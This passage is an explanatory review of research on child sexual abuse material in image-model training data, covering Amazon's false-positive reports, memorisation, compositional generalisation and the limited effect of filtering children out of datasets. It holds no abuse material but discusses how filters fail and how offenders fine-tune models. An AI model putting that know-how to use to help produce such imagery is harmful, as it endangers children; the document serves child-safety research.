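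Amazon's find looked much larger at first. In January 2026, The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) carried a Bloomberg investigation into hundreds of thousands of reports that Amazon had sent to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) during 2025. Amazon had scanned public web data for known CSAM and removed the matches before training its models. It had deliberately set a loose threshold for matches, which a spokesperson acknowledged produced many false positives.

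In an April letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) said that its software had flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025 and that human reviewers had confirmed only 4,376 of them, about 0.4%, as CSAM. It retracted the other 1,093,671 reports as false positives.

A detector can produce such a result even with a low false-alarm rate. Amazon says it scanned billions of items. If that means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless item in 1,800. But CSAM was so rare in the data that even this small error rate produced far more false alarms than real finds. Amazon's own reviewers made the final count, and outsiders cannot check it, but 4,376 confirmed items is a substantial number for one company to find in a year.

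The false reports created problems for NCMEC. Fallon McNulty, who runs its reporting line, told Bloomberg that Amazon gave almost no information about where the material had come from, so her staff could neither trace it nor get it taken down. Amazon has since supplied the web addresses it had for the confirmed items, and NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* notes that the company's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

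The reports also misled the public about the amount of AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC's form has a single "Generative AI" box, which companies tick both for generated images and for real abuse images found in training data. Pfefferkorn recounts in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC received 485,000 reports with this label in the first half of 2025, and that the press presented them as a flood of AI-generated CSAM. Amazon had sent 380,000 of them, none of which concerned generated images.

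Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that scans of their training data had also turned up potential CSAM, which they reported. Anthropic said it had searched its data but had made no such reports, and Meta would not say whether it had found any. McNulty said companies other than Amazon had made very few reports, but NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 12,000 reports in 2025, excluding Amazon's, of CSAM that companies said they had found in training data. Given Amazon's experience, that figure needs some caution, because NCMEC does not say how many of the reports a person had checked.

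## Did the abuse images in the data give models the ability to make more?

The abuse images may have contributed to models' ability to make more, but nobody has measured how much. Before December 2023, researchers thought the ability came from combining adult pornography with ordinary photographs of children. Thiel's discovery added another possible source but did not disprove the earlier explanation.

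### What the find changed

The earlier explanation rested partly on the assumption that the models had not learned from CSAM itself. Thiel's group and Thorn made that assumption in *Generative ML and CSAM*, published in June 2023. Thiel acknowledged this in his December report, in a passage quoted in Blaze Media's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset*. Once CSAM was found in LAION-5B, nobody could safely assume this about models trained on that dataset.

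Thiel set out to measure how far CSAM may have played a role in training, but his methods measured the dataset's contents, not their effect on a model. He wrote that the amount of CSAM did not necessarily mean that it had drastically changed the models' output beyond what they could already do by combining the concepts of sexual activity and children. He added, however, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, that "it likely does still exert influence".

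Some news reports were more definite. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children*, wrote that the images "have made it easier" for AI systems to produce explicit pictures of fake children. The Stanford Internet Observatory announced that models were "trained directly on CSAM", a claim about the data rather than its effect.

Thiel told Hendrix that the early models' ability came from learning from a combination of abuse images, adult sexual images and pictures of children. He also said that someone still needed to study how the abuse material had affected Stable Diffusion 1.5.

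### Four possible causes

A model might acquire the ability in any of four ways, and more than one could apply to the same model:

- It could learn from abuse images what such images generally look like. In that case, an otherwise identical model trained without the abuse images would be noticeably less capable.
- It could memorise a particular abuse image and reproduce it. Its output would then be a near copy of a training picture, and perceptual hash matching might recognise it.
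- It could combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children. The ability would then survive the removal of all CSAM from the training data, but should weaken if the developer also removed one of the two ingredients.
- Offenders could add the ability by training a finished model further on CSAM. The altered model would then be much more capable than the original.

The generated images that hotlines find rarely show which model made them, let alone how that model learned, so they are of limited help in choosing between these causes. They do suggest that memorisation doesn't explain every image, because IWF analysts (2026) have identified some that show known victims in scenes that never happened. These images could still come from a model that an offender had trained on pictures of the victim.

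### Why models memorise repeated pictures

A diffusion model is more likely to memorise a photograph that is duplicated in its training data. If thousands of different photographs have similar captions, no single photograph is the best guess, so the model learns what they have in common. But if one photograph appears hundreds of times with the same caption, the model can reduce its error by learning that photograph in detail. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) explains that the caption can then steer the model towards rebuilding the photograph.

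Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, measured how often this happened in an early version of Stable Diffusion. From its 160 million training pictures, they chose the 350,000 with the most duplicates. They generated 175 million images and looked for near copies of the originals. An automatic similarity measure found 94, and a check by eye raised the total to 109, about one in every 3,200 of the chosen pictures. Most of the copied pictures had appeared at least 100 times in the training data. The researchers also tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures in the dataset and recovered none.

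Models do not always need repetition to memorise a picture, though. The same researchers tested Google's Imagen, which was not public, and recovered 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training pictures. They also recovered three of the 500 most unusual, each of which had appeared only once. They thought Imagen memorised more because it was larger and had trained for longer on a smaller dataset.

The abuse images in LAION-5B seem to have had far fewer duplicates than the pictures recovered from Stable Diffusion. In the segment described by MediaPost, the most repeated image appeared eight times. If that is typical, Stable Diffusion probably did not memorise most of the abuse images. But any copies in other segments or behind dead links would raise the count, and a few images of well-known victims may have appeared much more often than the rest.

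### What later work adds

Research since 2023 helps explain why large models copy so little of their data. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that a model begins to produce good pictures after about the same amount of training regardless of dataset size. Memorisation begins later, and doubling the number of pictures roughly doubles the amount of training before it starts. A developer with a very large dataset can therefore stop training while the model is still producing new pictures. This result concerns the dataset as a whole, so it does not rule out earlier memorisation of a few heavily repeated pictures.

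The same reasoning suggests that copying is a greater danger when someone trains a model further on a small collection. An offender who does this with pictures of one victim may get near copies as well as new scenes.

Extraction studies probably undercount memorisation. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) points out that a model must have memorised something for anyone to extract it, but that a failed attempt does not prove the model hasn't memorised it. The result depends on the procedure, and some procedures miss a great deal. Models can also memorise part of a picture, which is harder to detect than a copy of the whole, according to research cited in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026). The 109 pictures recovered from Stable Diffusion are therefore a minimum.

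### Learning without copying

A model can learn from a set of pictures without being able to reproduce any of them. Nasr and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, which could make an entirely recognisable picture of Barack Obama that did not closely match any photograph in its training data. They did not count this as memorisation, but noted that it could still harm a person's privacy. For an abuse victim, a new and recognisable image could be as harmful as a copy.

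*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many training images three versions of Stable Diffusion needed to imitate a face or an art style. It compared celebrities, politicians and artistic styles that appeared in the training data with very different frequencies, and found that the models' pictures began to resemble the real face or style at between 200 and 600 training images.

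Stable Diffusion is therefore fairly unlikely to have learned any one victim's face from LAION-5B, since Thiel's 1,008 confirmed entries include duplicates and presumably cover many children. But his count was incomplete, so it remains possible.

The estimate is less informative about abuse imagery as a general category. The confirmed total is above 600, but a model may need more or fewer examples to learn a type of scene than to learn a face. Verma and colleagues also assumed that every picture of a subject contributes equally to learning, which may not be true of abuse images if their captions are vague or misleading.

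### Thorn's assessment of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a case study that Partnership on AI published in 2024, describes Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a "uniquely high risk". Its reasons include that the training data contained CSAM and that the model learned from sexual images of adults alongside ordinary images of children.

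Thorn recommends a separate measure against each danger. Developers should detect, remove and report any CSAM in their data, and avoid training the same model on both adult sexual content and pictures of children. Thorn calls removing CSAM necessary but not sufficient.

Thorn does not estimate how much of the risk comes from each source. Its evidence about which models offenders use reflects later training as well as the original data. People had trained the versions most popular in dark-web abuse communities further on adult sexual content, and offenders had trained some of those again on CSAM. Thorn therefore thinks cleaner original data would have had a limited effect unless the hobbyists who later altered the model had been equally careful.

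Later training by offenders cannot be the whole explanation, however. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), by Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, cites a 2026 paper by Göller and Steinebach as showing that even unaltered models have some potential to produce CSAM unintentionally. This does not show whether those models learned from abuse images or combined other material.

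Examining a model's files may reveal the effect of later training, which people often distribute as a small add-on to the main model. Africa and colleagues made 300 add-ons from harmless synthetic faces and tested whether software could tell from the weights alone, without generating any pictures, if the faces looked like those of adults, youths or children. The software scored 0.993 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But each add-on was trained on a single subject, so the test doesn't show whether the method could find traces of a thousand abuse images in a model trained on many millions of pictures.

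### The comparison that nobody has run

Training two models with the same settings and the same data, except for the CSAM removed from one dataset, would settle the question. Any consistent difference between the models would be due to the abuse images.

No laboratory could lawfully do this in the ordinary course of research, because it would have to keep CSAM and try to generate more.

Even without the legal obstacle, the experiment would be expensive. Nasr and colleagues estimated that training a single large diffusion model costs millions of dollars, so they ruled out another method, which estimates the influence of individual pictures by training hundreds of models on different parts of a dataset. Verma and colleagues, who worked with lawful images, estimated that finding the threshold for one subject by retraining could cost $10 million, so they compared different subjects within existing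 models instead.

A researcher would also struggle to recreate the original conditions, because many of the linked images are no longer online. If the abuse images had only a small effect, comparing one pair of models might not reveal it, because randomness in training makes even two runs on identical data give different results.

Later versions of Stable Diffusion offer a rough comparison. Stability AI said it trained version 2.0 on a subset of LAION-5B with less unsafe content (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and O'Brien and Hadero found that newer versions made harmful content much harder to produce. But filtering out unsafe content removes adult pornography as well as some CSAM, so if the newer models are less able to produce abuse images, the removal of either could be the reason.

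Researchers can make a cleaner comparison by using lawful material. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained with and without pictures of children, using a harmless stand-in concept. The experiment tests whether models can combine concepts they learned separately, but it cannot measure what the actual abuse images contributed.

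### The wrong done to the people shown

Using abuse images as training data wrongs the people in them, whether or not it makes a model more capable. Thorn describes the images as records of some of the worst moments of a child's life. Thorn objects to developers using those moments to generate any synthetic content, even content unrelated to abuse.

Training pictures shape a model's weights, so a model trained on data that includes CSAM has different weights from one trained on the same data without it. Thorn concludes from this that the abuse images have helped to shape everything the model produces, even a landscape. Their contribution to a landscape may be minute, but Thorn's objection does not depend on its size, or on the disputed question of whether a model that has memorised a picture legally contains a copy of it.

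This affects what should happen to existing models. If the ability to produce CSAM were the only concern, a host could keep offering a model once it had effective safeguards. Thorn, however, wants hosts to remove models trained on CSAM and to restore them only after someone has rebuilt them without it. Similarly, deleting duplicates from a dataset makes a model less likely to reproduce a victim's picture, but the remaining copy is still an image of that child's abuse.

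## Can an image model combine concepts that it never saw together?

Image models can often combine concepts that never appeared together in their training data, though not reliably. Researchers have withheld combinations of coloured shapes, handwritten digits and celebrity faces from small models, then checked whether the models could generate them. Success rates ranged from about 0.1% to 100%. Removing CSAM from the training data gives a developer less protection when the model is better at combining concepts.

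### What counts as a new combination

The usual example of compositional generalization is a chair shaped like an avocado, which a model can draw after seeing chairs and avocados only in separate pictures. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) cites this example but also shows Stable Diffusion 2.1 failing at a request that looks no harder. The model could draw lizards in unusual colours, but when asked for a panda in a new colour, it changed the background or the lighting instead. The researchers think the model had never seen pandas of different colours, and so had not learned that a panda's colour can vary.

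Outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained, so a convincing picture does not prove that the model combined concepts it never saw together. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, gives the example of a cat eating sushi with chopsticks. Models draw this convincingly, but their training data may have included cats eating sushi. Bradley therefore examined a model trained on a known collection of Flickr photographs. It could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, which was not in the collection.

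Okawa's team, based at Harvard, the University of Michigan and NTT Research, made the idea precise by describing each picture as a list of properties, such as shape, colour and size. A combination is new if no training picture has the same list, even though each item has appeared somewhere. They define the "concept distance" between two combinations as the number of properties in which they differ. If the training data contains red circles, red triangles and blue circles, a blue triangle is at a distance of one from both the red triangles and the blue circles. A purple triangle would be a different kind of test, because no training picture contains purple.

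### Why separate lessons can be enough

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, set out the reasoning in terms of probability. Let x be a picture and let a and b be two attributes, such as "chair" and "avocado-shaped". If a and b are conditionally independent given x, then

p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x) · p(b | x)

The left side is the probability of a picture given a request for both attributes. On the right, p(x) is how plausible the picture is as a picture, p(a | x) is how likely it is to count as a chair, and p(b | x) is how likely it is to count as avocado-shaped. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A model can learn p(a | x) from pictures labelled only as chairs or not chairs, and p(b | x) from pictures labelled only as avocado-shaped or not. No term requires a picture with both labels, so attributes learned separately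 determine what their combination should look like.

Suppose a model gives ordinary chairs a probability of 60%, avocados 39.9% and an avocado-shaped chair 0.1%. The ordinary chairs score 1 as chairs but only 0.0001 as avocado-shaped, while the avocados score 0.0001 as chairs and 1 as avocado-shaped. The avocado-shaped chair scores 0.9 on both. Multiplying each kind of picture's probability by its two scores, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives the avocado-shaped chair a probability of about 89%, up from 0.1%. An unusual picture can become by far the most likely if every ordinary picture fails one of the two requirements.

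The result depends on the starting figure of 0.1% being above zero. A model that matched its training data perfectly would give such chairs no probability, because the data contained none, and the product would then be zero. To combine concepts, a model must therefore give some probability to pictures slightly unlike those it has seen. It must also recognise a chair and an avocado shape in a picture unlike any that taught it either concept. The formula shows why a model can combine concepts, but it can't be used to tell how often a real model will do so.

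### When one attribute brings another with it

Two attributes are conditionally independent if, once the picture is fixed, knowing that it has one doesn't help predict whether it has the other. A model can easily learn from its training data that attributes depend on each other. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) describes a dataset in which every blond person is a woman, so a model trained on it learns "blond" as "blond woman". When asked for a blond man, the model treats "blond" and "man" as partly contradictory.

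In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained models on three versions of a dataset of handwritten digits in different colours. The models produced the requested pairing of digit and colour 99.98% of the time when all pairings were equally common, and also when some were rarer than others. But when some pairings were missing from the training data, the models produced them when asked only 33% of the time.

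The same researchers then used CelebA, a public collection of labelled celebrity photographs. They removed all the photographs of smiling men and trained a model on the rest, which showed smiling women, unsmiling women and unsmiling men. When they asked the model for smiling men, it produced them in about 2.5% of attempts.

The digit results also suggest that making a combination rare may achieve very little. A model could still learn it perfectly well from the examples that remained. Only complete absence made it difficult, and even then a third of the attempts succeeded. Gaudi and colleagues regard such successes as happening "by accident rather than design", because standard training rewards a model for matching its data and not for keeping attributes separate. That is a fair description of the training, but the model can still produce the combination. Someone willing to discard failures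 may not need a high success rate, since even at 2.5%, one attempt in 40 would work on average.

### Why the ability can appear suddenly

Okawa's team trained models on simple drawings of a circle or triangle, which was either red or blue and either large or small. Of the eight possible combinations, the models saw four in training: the large red circle and three others that each differed from it in one property. The researchers identified the combinations by codes instead of written descriptions, so that a misunderstood sentence could not cause a failure. They then tested whether a model could draw the four combinations it had not seen.

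The model could combine concepts it had never seen together, and it learned the combinations closest to its training data first. After about 20 passes through the data, it began to produce blue shapes that differed from the closest training examples in one property. The small blue triangle, which differed in two, appeared abruptly at around the 40th pass. The researchers believed this was the first demonstration of perfect compositional generalization on a vision task, although the task was artificial.

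Okawa and colleagues attributed the sudden improvement to the way the chances of success multiply. To draw a small blue triangle, the model must get the size, colour and shape all right. If these skills succeed independently, the chance of a correct picture is the product of the three separate chances. The model had learned shape and size fairly early but was slow to learn blue, because most of the training pictures were red. With shape and size each at 95% and colour at 10%, the product is only 9%. Raising colour alone to 90% increases the product to 81%.

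A similar jump occurs even if no single skill lags behind. The researchers illustrate this with a simple model of learning, in which each skill has a fixed chance p of being learned at each step and is never forgotten. After t steps, the chance that the model has learned all n skills is (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n. With p at 10% and three skills, the formula gives these results:

| Training steps | Chance of having learned one given skill | Chance of having learned all three |
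|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 7% |
| 10 | 65% | 28% |
| 20 | 88% | 68% |
| 30 | 96% | 88% |

Between steps 5 and 20, the chance of success at a single skill roughly doubles, while the chance of success at all three together rises about tenfold. Someone who tested only the combination at step 5 might conclude that the model could hardly produce it, even though it would soon be able to.

The formula also suggests that combining more skills does not take vastly more training. The chance of success passes 50% at step 7 for one skill, step 15 for three together, and step 22 for six together. Okawa and colleagues infer that a model that has learned many basic skills could gain a very large number of combinations with further training. Their formula assumes that the skills are independent, but the results for blond hair and smiling men give some reason to doubt this.

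The jump may come from how the researchers defined accuracy, as the product of the three separate scores. When they used an additive measure instead, progress looked smooth. The product is still the relevant measure for anyone who wants to know whether a model can produce a particular kind of picture, because a model that draws a small red triangle when asked for a small blue one has failed, even though it got the size and shape right.

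The training data also had to include combinations close to the one requested. In another version of the experiment, the only small shapes in the training data were blue triangles, so the model drew small triangles when the researchers asked for small circles. Further training on the missing combinations did not correct the error.

The researchers repeated part of the work on CelebA faces, using sex, smiling and hair colour as the properties. More distant combinations again tended to come later, but less consistently, and the model learned one unseen combination before it had mastered those in its training data. Okawa and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of women in the dataset. They compare their approach to using mice in medical research, which can suggest how something works but cannot show that it works the same way in people. Their figures are therefore not a direct measure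 of what a commercial image generator can do.

### Variety matters more than quantity

A large web dataset contains far more combinations than the eight in Okawa's study. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested what happens as the number of combinations grows. They trained models from scratch on simple computer-drawn shapes, so they knew exactly what each model had seen.

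For each pair of properties, the researchers drew up a grid of all the combinations. Four shapes and eight colours, for example, make a grid of 32 cells. The researchers trained a model on some of the cells and tested it on the rest. Every shape and every colour appeared in at least one training cell, so only the pairings were new in the test. They then checked whether each property was correct by taking simple measurements of the finished picture instead of judging it by eye.

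To separate variety from quantity, the researchers fixed the total number of training pictures at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 and spread them over more or fewer cells of the grid. Accuracy on the unseen cells rose with the number of cells covered, even though each covered cell then had fewer pictures. Adding pictures to cells already covered brought no consistent gain. With 10,000 pictures spread over three quarters of the grid, the models drew every missing combination correctly.

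Accuracy on unseen combinations seems to depend on how many other values each value was paired with in training. In grids of different sizes, with about 15,000 pictures each, accuracy was near 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours on average. It was between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. Training on triangles in only two colours does little to make a model represent colour separately from shape, but with six colours it apparently learns to.

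This may explain part of the difference between the earlier results. In the experiment with smiling men, the model had seen men with only one expression, so it could only have learned from the women that a man's expression can change.

Some properties were still much harder to combine than others:

| Properties combined | Accuracy on unseen pairs after seeing 25% of combinations | After seeing 75% |
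|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Colour 95%, shape 93% | Colour 100%, shape 100% |
| Colour and number of objects | Colour 80%, number 38% | Colour 100%, number 97% |
| Position and rotation | Position 65%, rotation 6% | Position 100%, rotation 100% |
| Size and shape | Size 26%, shape 34% | Size 72%, shape 94% |
| Shape and number of objects | Shape 13%, number 70% | Shape 10%, number 46% |

These figures are averages over six training runs, which sometimes differed greatly. Sethi and colleagues scored each property separately in this test, so the chance of getting both right could be lower than either figure. Even so, colour combined easily with almost anything, while shape and number never combined well. When the researchers asked for several objects of a given shape, the objects in most of the pictures touched and merged into one.

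The grid result is worrying for the composition problem. A web-scale dataset shows people in many different clothes, places and activities, so each concept appears with many others. If large models behave like the small ones, leaving one combination out of the training data would offer limited protection, because the model would learn how to produce it from the other combinations. But the researchers used plain shapes on a canvas 64 pixels wide and relied mainly on one type of network. They say it remains open how far their findings apply to natural images.

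### Hair and glasses

Kale and colleagues tested whether a model could combine concepts from photographs of real people. They trained it on 4,000 CelebA faces with blond hair and no glasses, together with a varying number of faces with glasses and another hair colour. No training face had both blond hair and glasses, according to the collection's labels, but the model could generate faces that did.

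The rate depended heavily on the number of glasses pictures. With 750, about 0.1% of the generated faces combined the two attributes, and with 1,000, about 1.5% did. Kale and colleagues connect this increase with the sharp threshold that Okawa's team had found in the number of examples a model needs. In that earlier work, the model needed about ten pictures of large blue circles to start changing colours, and more to change shapes.

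A rate of 1.5% is low, but it would mean about 15 such faces in every thousand. The lower figure, one face in a thousand, is less certain because even a few mistakes by whatever detector counted the combinations would matter.

A second test used black hair instead of blond and a different sampling method. Its model was trained on far fewer pictures of glasses than the first but produced the combination much more often, at rates of about 9% with 64 glasses pictures and 27% with 250. The sampling method may not explain the whole gap, because the hair colour also differed.

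Kale and colleagues distinguish between a model's propensity, which is how often it produces the combination under fixed, ordinary conditions, and its capability, which is what someone can get from it by trying. The first test measured propensity and the second measured capability. A company worried about accidental output might care mainly about propensity, but capability matters more for deliberate misuse, particularly of open-weight models.

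This weakens a suggestion by Okawa's team that a developer might not need to filter out every picture of a sensitive concept, because a model would not learn the concept from a number below the threshold. The second glasses test found no safe number in the range it covered. After seeing only 64 examples of glasses, the model still combined the attributes in nearly a tenth of its pictures. Kale and colleagues conclude that partial cleaning may work but that "the bar is high", and they recommend further tests on larger models. A threshold measured in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly a developer needs to clean a dataset.

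### How combinations go wrong

Sometimes a model includes every attribute in a request but gives them to the wrong objects. A request for a red cube and a blue ball, for example, may produce a blue cube and a red ball. Liu and colleagues reported this kind of confusion in DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model released in 2022. They suspected that the model compressed each description into a fixed-length list of numbers, which left too little room for the details of a complicated scene. The probability formula does not prevent the mistake either, because a picture of a blue cube and a red ball satisfies "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" individually.

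Models have similar trouble placing objects. Bradley asked SDXL, an open-weight model from 2023, for a photograph of a horse with a dog to its left and a cat to its right. The model rarely put all three animals in the correct places. She measured how strongly each word affected different parts of the picture and found that the effect was nearly the same everywhere. The word "cat", for example, did not mainly affect the right-hand side.

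Models may also blend concepts or add parts that nobody requested. *SEDGE* (2026) compares several recent generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, on unlikely subjects. When asked for a peacock eating ice cream, some drew a peacock only touching it. Requests for suitcases with wings produced extra wings or whole birds. The pictures show that newer models still had this problem, but they do not measure how often it occurs, because *SEDGE* uses them to illustrate the advantages of its own method.

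Small models are also poor at extrapolating beyond the range of values in their training data. Sethi and colleagues trained a model on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels. It could draw circles with radii up to about 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. When they trained a model on pictures of two to seven circles and asked for none, one, eight or nine, it succeeded about half the time. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 pictures made no clear difference.

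One value outside the range could also reduce the accuracy of other properties. In a model that controlled four properties, an unfamiliar position reduced shape accuracy from 100% to 32%, although the shapes were familiar. An unfamiliar size had no such effect. Skills can therefore interfere with one another, so the simple product is an approximation.

Weak extrapolation offers little reassurance about the composition problem. Ordinary web training data includes images of children and may include adult sexual content, so the danger is a new pairing of two familiar concepts. This corresponds to an empty cell inside the grid, and small models did much better on that kind of test than on circles larger than any in the training data. The wrong colours and misplaced animals are only slightly more reassuring, because those errors mostly arise in scenes with several objects, while hair and glasses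 are attributes of one person.

### Whether age and body are harder to combine

Hair and glasses are probably easier to combine than apparent age and an adult body. Bradley proves that concepts combine cleanly if each one controls its own part of the picture and the model uses only the relevant instruction when it fills in that part. She tested this by training models on computer-drawn scenes of one to three objects and asking for more. One model could place up to seven objects correctly. Another, trained on the same pictures but given the objects' positions in a different format, failed beyond three. Each region of the picture responded mainly to nearby positions in the successful model, while distant positions interfered in the other.

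Hair and glasses come close to meeting this condition. They occupy different parts of a portrait, and adding glasses changes little about the hair. But apparent age shows in the face, skin, height and proportions, so it affects much of the same area as the body does.

But a concept that affects the whole picture can still combine well with others. A watercolour style changes every part of a picture, and models readily produce watercolours of cats. Bradley suggests that such concepts may be separate in the model's internal representation even though they affect the same parts of the picture. She compared SDXL's internal responses to animals, art styles, foods and accessories. On a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means the same direction, concepts of the same kind scored 0.41 to 0.47 and concepts of different kinds scored 0.27 to 0.33, so the different kinds were only partly separate.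 She did not test age or body, and she describes the SDXL results as merely suggestive.

Sex is a closer comparison than glasses, because it too affects the whole face. The results are mixed. The model trained without images of smiling men produced them in only about 2.5% of attempts, while Okawa's models eventually learned new combinations of sex, smiling and hair colour, though combinations that included men took longer. The delay may have been due to the smaller number of men in the data rather than to sex being a difficult attribute to learn.

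Training data could also make age harder to separate. Lawful sexual images show only adults, so a model may learn adulthood as part of what such images are, just as it can learn "blond" as "blond woman". But web data also shows people of all ages in many other situations, and that kind of variety helped the Princeton models combine properties. Theory does not establish which effect is stronger. The hair-and-glasses rates don't either, because they come from a fairly small model trained on a few thousand portraits.

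## Does removing children or adult content from the training data prevent the combination?

Removing either children or adult content from the training data makes the combination harder to produce, but probably doesn't prevent it. Creţu and colleagues filtered children out of two training sets and then needed at most 12 attempts to get a harmless stand-in for the combination from the resulting models. They did not test removing adult content, which developers have tried with partial success.

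### The logic of concept filtering

CSAM combines two concepts, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct. A model can combine them only if it has learned both, so removing every picture of either one from the training data should, in theory, prevent the combination. It would also remove all the CSAM, including images that no hotline has verified, because every such image shows both concepts.

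A more drastic option is to remove people altogether. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier text-to-image model, GLIDE, whose developers did this and then could not get it to draw a person. That seems to be enough to stop people who can only send requests to a model from generating child sexual abuse material, but an image generator that can't draw people is of little use to most customers. Creţu's team therefore asked whether a narrower filter would be enough.

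A filter needs a definition of what it removes. The team counted any depiction of a human under 18 as a child, including paintings, sculptures and pictures of only part of a body, since a model could learn something about children from any of these. Paying people to check millions or billions of pictures against this definition would be extremely expensive, so developers use software, which misses some of the pictures it should remove.

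Filtering may also leave knowledge in parts of the model that the developer did not train. Developers usually reuse an existing text encoder, the part that turns words into numbers, because training a new one costs too much. If that encoder was trained on unfiltered data, it has already learned the words for children of every age, even if the network that generates the images was trained without any pictures of children.

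### Thorn's advice and the companies' pledges

Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit concerned with responsible technology, turned this logic into advice for developers. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which Stability AI, Hugging Face and five other companies helped write, recommends keeping depictions of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content. It does not specify which of the two to remove. A developer could follow it by training one model on adult content without children and another on family photographs without adult content.

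The recommendation covers only open models, and their developers need only make "best efforts". It is stricter about "de-ageing" models, which make people in pictures look younger and which film studios use on actors. Developers should not train these models on any adult sexual content. The models presumably have to learn what young people look like, so the adult content is the only part of the combination that developers can leave out.

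Ten companies committed to a set of accompanying principles in April 2024. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, joined later.

The companies' promise is vaguer than the advice. According to Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report*, they are "committed to addressing the risk" from having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in training data. A company could claim to address that risk without separating the two. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* is more specific. In it, the company promises to separate them in the training data for its image, video and audio models, and does not limit the promise to open models.

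Civitai told Thorn that it had no training data to clean because it only hosts models made by other people, and Thorn considered this consistent with Civitai's commitments. That is fair as far as it goes, but a pledge about a company's own training data does not cover the models that hobbyists train further on adult content. Metaphysic, a visual-effects company, reported four strategies, the first of which concerned consent from film studios.

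These were the companies' own accounts of their work. Stability AI promised to publish a transparency report every year from 2025, and Thorn issued its first annual update on the whole initiative that October.

In its case study of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Thorn explains why developers might not follow its advice. Companies complained that they had no technology to detect CSAM at scale and that cleaning data costs money without bringing any in. Hobbyists disagreed about whether AI-generated CSAM does harm and were generally sceptical that such measures work. Thorn proposed that large institutions release cleaned, externally audited datasets so that hobbyists would not have to clean the data themselves.

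### Training with and without pictures of children

The hobbyists' scepticism was hard to answer in 2024 because nobody had tested whether removing children from training data worked. Creţu's team, from research institutes in Germany and Switzerland and from Georgetown University in the United States, published the first test in December 2025. Creţu presented it in 2026 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference (Koltermann, 2026, *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*).

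The researchers used two public datasets. CC3M contains pictures of all kinds, with carefully cleaned captions. LAION-Face contains only pictures in which software detected a human face, and its captions are about as messy as those in LAION-5B. For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on the full dataset and another on what remained after filtering out pictures of children. The models had the same design as early versions of Stable Diffusion. The two models in each pair also shared a training method, picture order and random starting values, so any difference between them should be due to the filter.

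The filter was deliberately aggressive. It combined a long list of words for children with software that examined each picture and its caption. About 7% of the pictures in CC3M showed a child, but the filter removed 27.2% of the dataset. By the study's estimates, about three quarters of the pictures removed from CC3M showed no child, as did about 60% of those removed from LAION-Face.

Even so, many pictures of children remained. A slightly better filter would have taken an estimated 11,920 days (more than 32 years) to run on LAION-Face and cost $23,400. The researchers chose one that took nine days on eight powerful processors.

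The researchers used a child wearing glasses as the stand-in concept, with "wearing glasses" replacing sexually explicit conduct. They chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer takes that person for a child. More than 1,100 people recruited online rated the pictures without knowing the purpose of the study, and each picture was rated by at least three of them. A rating counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that the picture showed a child wearing glasses.

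| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Estimated pictures of children left | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed after filtering for a 95% chance of success | 12 | 9 |
| Average apparent age without filtering | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age after filtering | 15.0 | 15.4 |

The number of attempts needed depends on how often a single attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n. For that chance to first reach 95% at the 12th attempt, r must be about 22 to 24%, and for the ninth, about 28 to 31%. The filtered models therefore failed most of the time, but someone who can try again within seconds would hardly notice. When the researchers tried harder to get round the filter, they needed only nine attempts with CC3M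 and seven with LAION-Face.

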